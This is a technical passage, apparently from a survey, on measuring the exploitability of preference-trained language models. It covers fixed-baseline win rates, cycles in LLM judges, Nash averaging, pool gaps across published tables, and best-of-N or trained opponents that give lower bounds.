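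Averaging over judges can hide a loss. On one set of prompts, Hu and colleagues' larger image model beat its untuned version 77% of the time on average over the five scorers. Under CLIP, which rates how well an image matches its description, it won only 45.8% of the time, so its exploitability under that scorer alone is at least 0.04. The five scorers had also ranked the images used for training.

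Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the judges differ. Two older models appear in both the INPO and MNPO papers. From the first paper to the second, Tulu-2-DPO-70B fell from 21.2% to 8.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but rose from 15.0% to 27.9% on Arena-Hard. Mixtral-8x22B fell from 30.9% to 9.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and rose from 36.4% to 41.0% on Arena-Hard. The gap between two methods also varies between papers. INPO led SPPO by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 in its own paper and by 0.1 points in the MNPO paper's rerun, which used a different starting model as well as a different judge.

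Some of the reported differences are also within sampling error. A win rate over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, and one over 500 prompts up to 2.2. MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval 2 is 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit of the KL penalty as a clear margin, but with the preference model the gain is 1.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 on Arena-Hard. Comparing two models on the same prompts can reduce the error, but neither paper gives error bars with these scores.

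### The more exploitable policy can rank first

The table shows each policy's score against three possible baselines in a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

| Policy | Baseline A | Baseline B | Baseline C | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.20 |
| always B | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0.20 |
| always C | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
| one third each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

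With B as the baseline, "always A" scores 70% and ranks first, although it loses to C 70% of the time. With C as the baseline, it ranks last. The von Neumann winner scores 50% against each of the three baselines, so it never ranks first.

Win rates can mislead in the same way during training. In the mirror-descent run worked out by hand earlier, the policy's win rate against B rises from 46% after six updates to 60% after twelve, while its exploitability more than doubles, from 0.041 to 0.088. A developer who tracked only the win rate would see steady improvement.

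A developer who trains directly for the score wants the policy with the highest win rate against $b$, which is by definition a best response to $b$. With a KL penalty, the solution is the regularised best response derived earlier, with the baseline as the opponent. Suppose the reference policy is the uniform mixture, B is the baseline and $\beta = 0.1$. Training then produces a policy that answers A about 87% of the time and B about 12%. This raises the score from 50% to 67% and exploitability from zero to 0.15.

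Some methods deliberately optimize against a fixed opponent. Zhang and colleagues describe the original, offline version of IPO as learning the best policy against the reference policy. INPO and MNPO don't train on a benchmark's stored answers, so they aren't directly optimized to beat them. But a developer who trains twenty models and releases the one with the highest benchmark score is selecting, more weakly, for a best response to the baseline.

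The multiplayer gap of Wu and colleagues measures how much a policy could gain by switching to another policy while its opponents stay fixed. If the only opponent is a copy of the policy, the gap equals the regularised exploitability, which is half of the two-player duality gap defined in the same paper. If the opponents are other fixed policies, a gap of zero shows only that the policy is a best response to them. For example, without a regularisation penalty, "always A" has a gap of zero when its opponent is "always B".

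### How often judges produce cycles

These reversals would matter little if judges rarely had cyclic preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for such cycles on the AlpacaEval prompts with 20 models. The main judge was GPT-4 Turbo, with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. For each pair of answers, they computed the judge's preference from the probabilities it gave to the two verdicts, averaged over both presentation orders and two calls per order.

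Xu and colleagues first counted any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, then repeated the count without this rule. The rates below are percentages of prompts on which the judge's three verdicts were inconsistent.

| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 0.25 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
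| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.25 |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Only the rates without ties measure cycles, and they are low compared with the 25% of prompts on which random verdicts would form a cycle. The higher rates, which include ties, also count patterns such as A tying with B, B tying with C, and A beating C. A Bradley–Terry model produces this pattern when the three scores are 0.12, 0.06 and 0, because differences of 0.06 count as ties and a difference of 0.12 doesn't.

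GPT-4 Turbo's highest rate of cycles, 2.9% (23 of 805 prompts), comes from the three models closest in quality. On 22 of those prompts, at least one of the judge's verdicts changed with the order of the answers. Asking the judge to reason before deciding raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47, while giving it a checklist left the number at 23. *ELSPR* (2025), which tries to remove inconsistent comparisons from the data used to train judges, says that even models like GPT-4 show significant intransitivity and that this severely undermines the reliability of their verdicts. The rates that Xu and colleagues found for actual cycles are too low to support the claim about reliability.

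Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models in their main setup, where 20 models form 1,140 groups of three. When they used a single call with a random order for each comparison, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Cycles can affect more than 1% or 2% of prompts in training, because 64 answers to a prompt contain 41,664 groups of three. Even if only 0.25% of those groups formed cycles, there would be about 100 cycles per prompt on average. Most of them may be harmless, because a cycle among answers that all lose to some other answer doesn't affect the von Neumann winner. As more direct evidence, Hosseini and colleagues found that one answer beat all the others in about three quarters of samples. The remaining quarter doesn't measure how much harm cycles do, because a policy that always gives one answer from the leading cycle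 loses very little if every win rate in that cycle is 51%. Both studies used models as judges, so neither shows how often people's preferences form cycles.

### Changing the baseline

Xu and colleagues also ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any given pair of rankings.

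The same data contained no cycle between models, so the changes in rank must have another cause. Win rates can order models consistently and still not fit a single set of scores. For example, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If a single set of scores fit these results, GPT-4 Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The two leading models are therefore tied when GPT-4o is the baseline and four points apart when Claude 3 Opus is. Nearly equal models can swap ranks after a much smaller change, so counting unchanged ranks can penalize even slight shifts in win rate.

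Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even when the judge ranks the answers to every prompt consistently, with no cycles. Suppose model X gives a middling answer to every prompt, while model Y gives an unbeatable answer to half the prompts and a poor one to the other half. A weak baseline whose answers fall between poor and middling loses to X every time and to Y half the time, so X ranks higher. A stronger baseline whose answers fall between middling and unbeatable always beats X but still loses to Y half the time, so Y ranks higher. The best opponent gives the unbeatable answer to every prompt. It beats X 100% of the time and Y 75% of the time (counting ties as half), so the exploitability is 0.5 for X and 0.25 for Y. X is therefore more exploitable than Y, even though it ranks higher against the weak baseline.

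Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice matters for rankings. They took 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, and had each of five judges compare every pair of models, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then checked how well a ranking based on one baseline reproduced the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, with a Kendall correlation of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with 0.818. In terms of pairs, the ranking based on Gemma disagreed with the full ranking about 5 of 231 pairs, and the one based on o3 about 21. (The paper also gives a second set of values for this judge, which are slightly higher but have the same spread.)

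The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Rankings from all pairs correlated with human rankings at 0.33 to 0.51, depending on the judge, a spread of 0.18. For a fixed judge, the correlations for the best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31.

A strong baseline is poor at ranking other models because it wins most of the comparisons. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts contributed almost nothing to the ranking of the rest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model wins 55% of the prompts on which two models' results differ, it takes 617 such prompts to tell the two apart. To yield that many, a benchmark needs 1,372 prompts with o3 as the baseline, or about 1,000 with the most informative baseline. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 both have fewer prompts than either figure.

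They recommend a baseline of middling strength for leaderboards, but a strong one is better for detecting exploitability. A baseline gives a lower bound on the tested model's exploitability only if it beats that model, which a strong baseline is more likely to do. In the example of X and Y, only the unbeatable baseline's win rates give the exact exploitability of both models.

### The case for a fixed baseline

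Much of the criticism so far depends on cycles or on uneven quality. Suppose instead that a score $r(y)$ determines the preferences, as in a Bradley–Terry model. The win rate of an answer against any baseline is then

$$w_b(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim b}\left[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\right],$$

and every term increases with $r(y)$. The answer with the highest score is therefore the best response to every baseline, so training against any of them leads towards a von Neumann winner. Policies that each give a single answer to a single prompt also have the same ranking under every baseline, and that ranking agrees with their exploitability. Reversals like the one between X and Y need policies whose quality varies.

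Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges violate transitivity on individual prompts, but expect transitivity to hold well enough on average over a benchmark. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models in their main experiment, which supports this expectation. A smaller check in *LaoBench* (2025), a Lao-language benchmark, also supports it. Replacing the baseline with Claude Opus 4.1 changed the win rates but left the rankings largely stable.

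Large gains can also simply mean that the model got better, rather than that it holds a lucky place in a cycle. This is probably true of INPO, which raised its starting model's win rate from 16.0% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 10.2% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard, without training on either baseline's answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, also rose from 73.4% to 80.8%.

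The INPO experiments also suggest that most of the improvement had little to do with cycles. Zhang and colleagues trained one version with a preference model and another with a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose preferences can't form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry version reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.7% on Arena-Hard, achieving 81% and 89% of the other version's gains. The remainder might come from handling cycles, but the preference model was also more accurate on a separate test. MNPO's main version learned from a scalar reward model too. Its benchmark results therefore give little support to Wu and colleagues' claim that the multiplayer method better captures varied human preferences, especially since no people judged the answers.

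The practical advantage of a fixed baseline is that it requires fewer matches. Comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 matches, while adding a model to a benchmark with a fixed baseline takes one. The loss of accuracy can be small. Xu and colleagues found that the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking had a Spearman correlation of 95.0% with the human rankings of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. Using all pairs raised the correlation only to 96.4%.

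Stored answers also don't change, so a developer can compare this year's model with last year's, but only if the judge and the prompts stay the same too. Wu and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's usual judge because they considered it outdated, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for Arena-Hard. A paper that reports a score on either benchmark therefore needs to state the baseline, the judge and the version.

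## Head-to-head comparisons among trained models

Several papers on Nash-style training compare their models with each other as well as with a fixed baseline. Each model then faces several opponents, and the one that does best against it gives the highest lower bound on its exploitability.

### From a table to a game

Suppose a pool contains $K$ models, and let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of model $i$ against model $j$, with $W_{ii} = 1/2$. The table then defines a small preference game in which the players choose models instead of responses. The pool gap of model $i$ is

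$$G_{\text{pool}}(i) = 2\max_j W_{ji} - 1 = 1 - 2\min_j W_{ij}.$$

A model's pool gap is twice the distance from 50% down to the lowest win rate in its row, or zero if no win rate in the row is below 50%. The pool is a subset of all possible opponents, so the pool gap never exceeds the true gap. Adding an opponent can raise a model's pool gap but can't lower it.

A player may also mix models, drawing one at random for each prompt. An equilibrium over the pool is a mixture $p$ that solves a linear programme:

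$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i W_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1,\; p_i \ge 0.$$

The best $v$ is always 1/2. In social choice theory the solution is called a maximal lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that almost every table has exactly one, although ties can produce several.

Three Go programs form a real cycle that illustrates the calculation. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports that a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat one with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy version beat an older program, Zen, in almost every game, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings, the chess version of Bradley–Terry scores, gave the wrong favourite in two of these three matches. In a cycle of three, each program's share of the equilibrium is proportional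 to the winning margin in the match between the other two.

| Program | Most successful opponent | Opponent's win rate | Pool gap | Share of the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, value network | Zen | 60% | 0.2 | 62.5% |
| AlphaGo, policy network | AlphaGo, value network | 70% | 0.4 | 12.5% |
| Zen | AlphaGo, policy network | 100% | 1.0 | 25% |

Zen has the largest possible pool gap, yet its share of the mixture is twice the policy version's, because without Zen the mixture would be vulnerable to the value version. A model's pool gap therefore does not measure how useful the model is in a mixture.

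### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed a ranking method around this kind of game, which they call Nash averaging:

1. Convert every win rate to log-odds, $A_{ij} = \log\big(W_{ij}/(1 - W_{ij})\big)$.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game with payoffs $A$. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly (the one with maximum entropy).
3. Score each model by its average log-odds against that equilibrium.

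The main attraction of Nash averaging is that adding copies of a model doesn't change the scores. In one of their examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6 (a 99% win rate), so all three average zero. If C is entered twice, a plain average over opponents gives B a score of +1.15 and A a score of −1.15, because B's win over C and A's loss to C each count twice. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies and still scores every model at zero. This matters for language models because comparison tables often include several checkpoints from the same training run. Copies don't change the pool gap either, since it takes a maximum over opponents.

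Because of step 1, the method doesn't generally return a von Neumann winner of the pool. In the Go cycle, if the policy version's win rate against Zen is set to 99% to keep the log-odds finite, the log-odds equilibrium is 79% value version, 7% policy version and 14% Zen. This mixture loses 54.5% of its games against Zen, so its pool gap is 0.09. Solving the game on the win rates themselves would give the guarantee about win rates.

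Nash averaging also has a version for agents and tasks, in which a second player picks the tasks hardest for the agents. On 54 Atari games, this version raised human players to a tie for first place with the best programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a method may assess agents on only a few of the tasks and offers no way to give important tasks more weight. These objections don't apply to the pool gap, because there the opponent picks a model and the prompts keep their weights.

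### Equilibria over public leaderboards

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved the linear programme using votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The solution was a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model in their pool beat it overall.

They warn that such a result can depend heavily on who votes. In their example, English-language and Spanish-language voters both prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English-language voters prefer 1 to 3 while Spanish-language voters prefer 3 to 1. Within each group, the preferred model wins 80% of the time. With 49% English-language voters, the equilibrium is about half model 1 and half model 3, with 1% for model 2. With 51%, it is model 1 alone. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted that a tiny change in the data can make the equilibrium jump in this way.

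Small changes in the table change the gap only slightly. If every entry in an estimated table is within $e$ of its true value, every mixture's estimated pool exploitability is also within $e$ of its true value. In the example, someone who keeps using the first mixture after the English share rises to 51% loses at most 50.6% of comparisons. A pool gap is therefore a more stable result to report than a list of winners.

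A worse problem is that the pooled table hides differences between groups of voters. With 51% English-language voters, model 1 has a pool gap of zero, but model 3 beats it 80% of the time among Spanish-language voters, which gives a gap of 0.6. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose maximising the worst win rate over groups of voters as well as over opponents. When they split the LMArena votes by the language of the prompt, the solution was spread over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

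Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) go further in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* by learning a separate equilibrium for each prompt or user group. As in the earlier example of short and long answers, an opponent who chooses afresh for each prompt can win more, so this version of the game gives a higher lower bound on exploitability. It also needs a table for every prompt, but voters see only a few models on any one prompt, so a prediction model has to fill in the rest. Its errors then affect the equilibrium. Ma and colleagues correct each prediction by the difference between observed and predicted verdicts, giving more weight to comparisons that voters were unlikely to see. They prove that, with this correction, small errors in the prediction model affect the exploitability of the learned equilibrium only through products of errors.

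Raw counts are unsuitable for picking the best rival on each prompt, because noise inflates the estimated exploitability, as it also inflates estimates of the partition function. If a model ties with ten rivals and the judge gives ten verdicts per rival and prompt, picking the best rival from raw counts gives an exploitability of about 0.24 instead of zero.

### EGPO's table

Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with five other methods in direct matches. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and then trained it with each method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Another gemma-2-2b-it, which they had trained on public preference data, judged the matches. It also supplied the preferences during training, so the win rates at least measure performance in the game the methods were trying to solve.

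Each method produced ten checkpoints, one per epoch. Zhou and colleagues kept each method's two best checkpoints against the starting model and compared these twelve across methods. The pool gaps below are calculated from the win rates in those comparisons. Nash-MD-PG is a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD.

| Model (epoch) | Win rate against the starting model | Lowest win rate against a rival | Pool gap |
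|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO (8) | 77.4% | 52.1%, MPO (7) | 0 |
| EGPO (5) | 76.9% | 50.6%, MPO (7) | 0 |
| MPO (7) | 71.9% | 47.9%, EGPO (8) | 0.042 |
| MPO (8) | 70.2% | 46.9%, EGPO (8) | 0.062 |
| Nash-MD (10) | 72.9% | 44.6%, EGPO (5) | 0.108 |
| Nash-MD (8) | 72.8% | 44.0%, EGPO (5) | 0.120 |
| Online IPO 1 (6) | 72.8% | 42.6%, EGPO (5) | 0.148 |
| Online IPO 1 (8) | 71.8% | 42.1%, EGPO (5) | 0.158 |
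| Online IPO 2 (6) | 66.8% | 33.8%, EGPO (5) | 0.324 |
| Online IPO 2 (9) | 66.3% | 33.8%, EGPO (8) | 0.324 |
| Nash-MD-PG (4) | 55.2% | 26.2%, EGPO (5) | 0.476 |
| Nash-MD-PG (8) | 55.1% | 25.8%, EGPO (8) | 0.484 |

Direct matches between the trained models give lower bounds on the duality gap, but matches against the starting model don't, because all twelve models beat it. Nash-MD at epoch 10 wins only 44.6% of the time against EGPO at epoch 5, so its duality gap is at least 10.8 points if the measured win rate is right.

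EGPO loses to no rival in the table. Its lower bound is zero, which every policy satisfies, so this certifies nothing about its distance from a von Neumann winner. Even within the pool, one comparison is missing. Zhou and colleagues didn't play the two EGPO checkpoints against each other, and unless they tie exactly, one of them has a positive pool gap. (Khalaf and colleagues enter a tie wherever a pair has no votes. That keeps the programme solvable, but it can hide a loss.)

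Selecting checkpoints by their performance against the starting model may also have excluded EGPO's strongest opponents, because a checkpoint that would have beaten EGPO could have done less well against the starting model. The results for MPO make this concern more serious. Its two checkpoints score 71.9% and 70.2% against the starting model, behind Nash-MD's 72.8% and 72.9%, but MPO beats Nash-MD in all four direct pairings, with win rates from 50.8% to 53.6%.

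This result is a reversal, in which the model with the lower score against a third model wins the direct match. Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence that the judge's preferences are non-transitive, but a cycle would require the starting model to beat MPO, and it loses that match by a wide margin. Every comparison in the table fits one order, in which each method's checkpoints beat all those of the methods after it: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, Online IPO 1, Online IPO 2, Nash-MD-PG, starting model.

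A reversal contradicts the idea that one Bradley–Terry score per model explains all the win rates. Based on their results against the starting model, Nash-MD (10) should have beaten MPO (7) about 51% of the time, but it won 47.3%. A reversal can still occur when responses have a consistent ranking. In the earlier example of models X and Y, suppose Y gives its unbeatable answer to 60% of prompts instead of half. Y then beats X 60% of the time, although X still does better against the weak baseline.

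### Sampling error

With $n$ independent comparisons, a win rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. A 95% interval of ±2 points therefore takes about 2,400 comparisons, and an interval of ±1 point takes about 9,600. The error in the duality gap is twice the error in the win rate, so estimating the gap to within 2 points takes about 9,600 comparisons per pair.

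Each number in EGPO's table averages 1,000 comparisons, but these are not independent, since they consist of ten pairs of responses for each of 100 prompts. If one model is better at a prompt, it tends to win several of the ten. With a correlation of $\rho$ between results on the same prompt, the standard error can be as high as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 9\rho}{4000}}.$$

The 95% interval is then up to plus or minus 3.1 points if $\rho = 0$, 5.2 points if $\rho = 0.2$ and 9.8 points if $\rho = 1$. (The judge returns probabilities, which vary less than win-or-lose verdicts, so the real intervals are probably narrower.)

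By this standard, neither half of the reversal is secure, because Nash-MD's lead against the starting model is only 0.9 to 2.7 points and MPO's direct win rates exceed 50% by only 0.8 to 3.6 points. MPO wins all four direct matches, but if they share prompts and responses, they are much weaker evidence than four separate experiments. EGPO's win rates of 50.6% to 53.1% against MPO are no more secure, but its win rates of around 74% against Nash-MD-PG are far outside any of these intervals.

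Choosing the worst opponent by its measured win rate also biases the pool gap upward. If a model ties with ten rivals, and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest of the rivals' measured win rates will average up to 2.4 points above 50%. This produces a pool gap of almost 0.05, which is larger than the gap for MPO (7) in the table. To avoid this bias, an evaluator can choose the worst opponent on half of the prompts and measure its win rate on the other half.

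### Two more tables

Tiapkin and colleagues publish a smaller table with much tighter estimates. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, trained it further with three methods, and used the larger Gemma3-27B-IT to compare the results. Their 99.9% intervals are about plus or minus 1.1 points for matches with the starting model and 1.7 points for other matches.

| Model | Against the starting model | Lowest win rate against another model | Pool gap |
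|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4%, Online DPO | 0 |
| Online DPO | 93.3% | 46.6%, Nash Prox | 0.069 |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 43.7%, Nash Prox | 0.125 |
| Starting model | – | 5.7%, Nash Prox | 0.887 |

Online IPO is 0.4 points ahead of Online DPO against the starting model, which is well within the error. In their direct match, Online IPO wins only 47.2%, and the upper end of the interval is below 49%, so that loss is real. The table doesn't establish a reversal, because Online IPO's lead against the starting model may be noise. The results also don't form a cycle, since Nash Prox beats Online DPO, Online DPO beats Online IPO, and all three beat the starting model.

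The table also shows that win rates against a very weak opponent do little to distinguish stronger models. Nash Prox's win rate against the starting model is only 0.7 points higher than Online IPO's, but Nash Prox beats Online IPO 56.3% to 43.7% head-to-head. A developer with a fixed number of comparisons learns more about exploitability from matches between strong models.

Online DPO's second place is surprising because it diverged in the same paper's simulations. Perhaps the text game has fewer harmful cycles than the simulated one, or Online DPO's policy may have a serious weakness that neither of the two trained rivals exploits. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken around a thousand GPU-hours, so the pool lacks two of the most relevant opponents. The evaluation judge is also a different model from the training judge, so these pool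 gaps are measured in a different game from the one the methods were trained on.

The experiments that introduced Nash-MD had a larger pool, with 14 models that summarise text and PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The methods include self-play, ordinary RLHF and several versions of Nash-MD-PG, in which the policy trains against a blend of itself and the starting model. A selection:

| Model | Against the starting model | Most successful opponent | Pool gap |
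|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG, blend weight 0.125 | 98.2% | none above 50% | 0 |
| Nash-MD-PG, blend weight 0.375 | 98.7% | first model, 53.0% | 0.060 |
| Nash-EMA, average policy | 98.0% | first model, 55.3% | 0.106 |
| Self-play | 98.3% | first model, 59.2% | 0.184 |
| RLHF | 99.0% | first model, 59.8% | 0.196 |
| Nash-EMA, last policy | 96.1% | first model, 73.0% | 0.460 |
| Trained only against the starting model | 94.3% | RLHF, 85.2% | 0.704 |

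Both Nash-EMA rows are from the run with the slower moving average. RLHF has the highest win rate against the starting model but still loses to the first model about 60% of the time. If one score per model determined all win rates, RLHF would be expected to win that match 64% of the time, although small errors in win rates this close to 100% change the prediction a lot. The model trained only to beat the starting model does worst against it, which shows how far training can fall short of a best response, at least when a different judge decides. Nash-EMA's average policy has a much smaller pool gap than its last policy, as theory suggests it might.

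This table contains a cycle in which Nash-EMA's average policy beats RLHF 51.0% of the time, RLHF beats self-play 51.1%, and self-play beats the average policy 51.2%. Distinguishing any one of these win rates from a tie would take roughly 7,000 to 10,000 independent comparisons. Even if the cycle were real, it would not affect this pool's equilibrium, which consists only of the first model in the table, because all three models in the cycle lose to that model.

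Nash-MD-PG with a blend weight of 0.125 ranks first here but last of the six methods in EGPO's table. The two experiments differ in the task, the judge, the models and the code, so the results don't contradict each other. A pool gap describes one trained model in one pool and is weak evidence about a training method in general.

Liu and colleagues also compared trained models head to head and found that INPO got worse after its sixth iteration. Earlier checkpoints are convenient opponents because they already exist, and a model that loses to one of its own earlier checkpoints has a positive duality gap regardless of its benchmark score.

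### Cycles between models without cycles between responses

A cycle between models is weaker evidence about the judge than it looks. Suppose every answer has a quality from 1 to 9, and the judge always prefers the higher number. Three models each give one of three answers with equal probability:

| Model | Qualities of its answers | Beats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4, 9 | second | 5/9 |
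| Second | 1, 6, 8 | third | 5/9 |
| Third | 3, 5, 7 | first | 5/9 |

The first match has nine equally likely pairs of answers. The 9 wins all three of its pairs, and the 2 and the 4 each beat the 1, for a total of five wins. The other two matches work out the same way. So the models form a cycle even though the judge ranks all nine answers consistently. The construction is an old dice puzzle with answers in place of the numbers on the faces.

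Within this pool, the first model loses to the third 5 times in 9, so its pool exploitability is 5/9 − 1/2, or 0.056, and its pool gap is 0.11. A policy that always gives the answer of quality 9 beats the first model's answers of quality 2 and 4 and ties with its answer of quality 9, for a win rate of 83%. The first model's true exploitability is therefore 0.333, six times its pool exploitability.

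The equilibrium over the pool is even more exploitable. It picks each of the three models a third of the time, so it gives all nine answers equally often. None of the three models beats this mixture, so its pool gap is zero. But always answering with quality 9 beats it 94% of the time, for an exploitability of 0.444 out of a possible 0.5. Choosing between the first model and the mixture by pool gap would therefore favor the more exploitable one. The first model already gives the winning answer a third of the time, but no policy in the pool gives it every time.

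## Searching for or training an opponent that wins

In the dice example, the first model gives answers of quality 2, 4 and 9, and its strongest rival in the pool beats it 56% of the time. An opponent that draws five answers from that model and gives the best one beats it 79% of the time. So a developer can freeze the model and build a strong opponent for it instead of waiting for one to appear.

An opponent can be trained using each response's win rate against the frozen model as the reward. Like a baseline or a rival, this opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability.

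### Best-of-N search

The simplest search trains nothing. For each prompt, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw $N$ candidate responses from some policy $q$.
2. Have the judge compare each candidate with $m$ responses from the frozen model.
3. Keep the candidate with the most wins.
4. Compare that candidate with new responses from the frozen model, and record only this new win rate.

The average of the new win rates over prompts, minus one half, estimates a lower bound on exploitability.

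Step 4 is necessary because the candidate with the most wins is partly lucky. Suppose 64 candidates each have a true win rate of 50% against the model, and the judge gives 20 win-or-lose verdicts on each. The apparent winner will score about 76% on average, so an evaluator who stops at step 3 reports an exploitability of 0.26 for a model with no weakness. In step 4 the same candidate wins 50% of the time. The table gives the apparent winner's average score for other search sizes, again assuming no real gap.

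| Candidates | 20 comparisons each | 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69% | 59% |
| 64 | 76% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 66% |

The new comparisons need new responses from the model as well as new verdicts. A candidate may have won because the 20 responses it faced were unusually poor, and judging the same pairs again would not correct for that.

Noise also weakens the search. Suppose one of the 64 candidates has a true win rate of 70% and the others win 50% of the time. With 20 comparisons each, the search picks the good candidate only 31% of the time, and the re-scored win rate averages 56%. With 100 comparisons each, it does so about 95% of the time, and the average rises to 69%. Both averages are valid lower bounds, but with 20 comparisons the search misses most of the weakness.

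With 500 prompts, 64 candidates per prompt and 20 comparisons per candidate, the search takes 640,000 judgements, while re-scoring with 20 new comparisons per prompt takes 10,000. Dropping poor candidates early avoids most of the judgements without harming the final figure.

The choice of $q$ limits what the search can find. In the cycle with 70% win rates, suppose we search for an opponent to "always A" and draw the candidates from that model itself. Every candidate is A, so the estimated exploitability is zero, although the true value is 0.2. Drawing candidates from several models helps, but the search still misses rare answers. For 64 candidates to include a certain kind of answer with 90% probability, $q$ has to produce that kind at least 3.5% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their sampling method, which can only reweight responses that the base model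 already produces.

Best-of-N opponents also stay very close to $q$. With 64 candidates, their KL divergence from it is at most $\log 64$, or 4.2.

### Training the opponent

Reinforcement learning can move an opponent much further, because it changes the weights. The protocol has five steps:

1. Fix the model's weights, temperature and system prompt, and divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets.
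2. Start the opponent as a copy of the frozen model or of another model.
3. On each training prompt, sample a response from both, and reward the opponent if the judge prefers its response.
4. Choose among the opponent's checkpoints and random seeds by their win rates on the validation prompts.
5. Measure the chosen opponent's win rate on the test prompts, with new responses from both sides.

The average reward for a response $y$ in step 3 is $P(y \succ \pi \mid x)$. Unlike the log-partition estimator, this training needs only one comparison per response, because the gradient is linear in the reward and so the noise averages out.

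A copy of the frozen model is a convenient starting point because it initially wins half its comparisons, which gives it both wins and losses to learn from. But answers that are rare for the frozen model are also rare for the copy, and those may be the ones that win. A stronger model starts ahead and may give a higher bound without any training. Either start can fail, so it makes sense to try both and keep the better opponent.

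Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep such training stable. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training moves the opponent towards the regularised best response, with the opponent's starting model as the reference policy. The opponent's win rate, without the penalty subtracted, is still a valid lower bound on the original exploitability for any $\beta$. Repeating the run with several penalty weights shows how far an opponent has to move from its starting model to win, say, 60% of the time. This distance matters because a weakness that takes 2 units of divergence to exploit is easier for others to find than one that takes 200.

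Test prompts have a narrower purpose here than in ordinary machine learning. An opponent may memorise answers that beat the model on the training prompts but fail to beat it on any others, so test prompts are needed to show whether a single network wins in general. Memorised wins still count towards unrestricted exploitability, provided that both models generate new answers and the judge gives new verdicts. A win rate of 70% on training prompts and 52% on test prompts would suggest that the model has many separate weaknesses but no general one that this opponent could learn.

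Training an opponent takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary RLHF run, and the result applies to one frozen policy. Martin and Sandholm (2023) point out in *ApproxED* that a small change in one player's strategy can cause a large jump in the best response. In the 70% cycle, the best response to a policy that gives A slightly more often than B and C is to always give C, but if B becomes slightly more common than the others, the best response is to always give A. An opponent that wins against one checkpoint may therefore tie with the next, even if the next is no harder to beat.

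Martin and Sandholm deal with this by training a network that takes a strategy as input and outputs a response to it. Alternatively, they keep an ensemble of candidate opponents and use the best one at each step. In both versions, the strategy trains at the same time to lower its approximate exploitability. The methods outperformed earlier ones on a range of continuous games. This approach makes sense for training, but using the same opponent to measure exploitability would be circular, because the policy has learned to resist it. The final estimate needs an opponent that took no part in the training.

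### The record in poker, chess and Go

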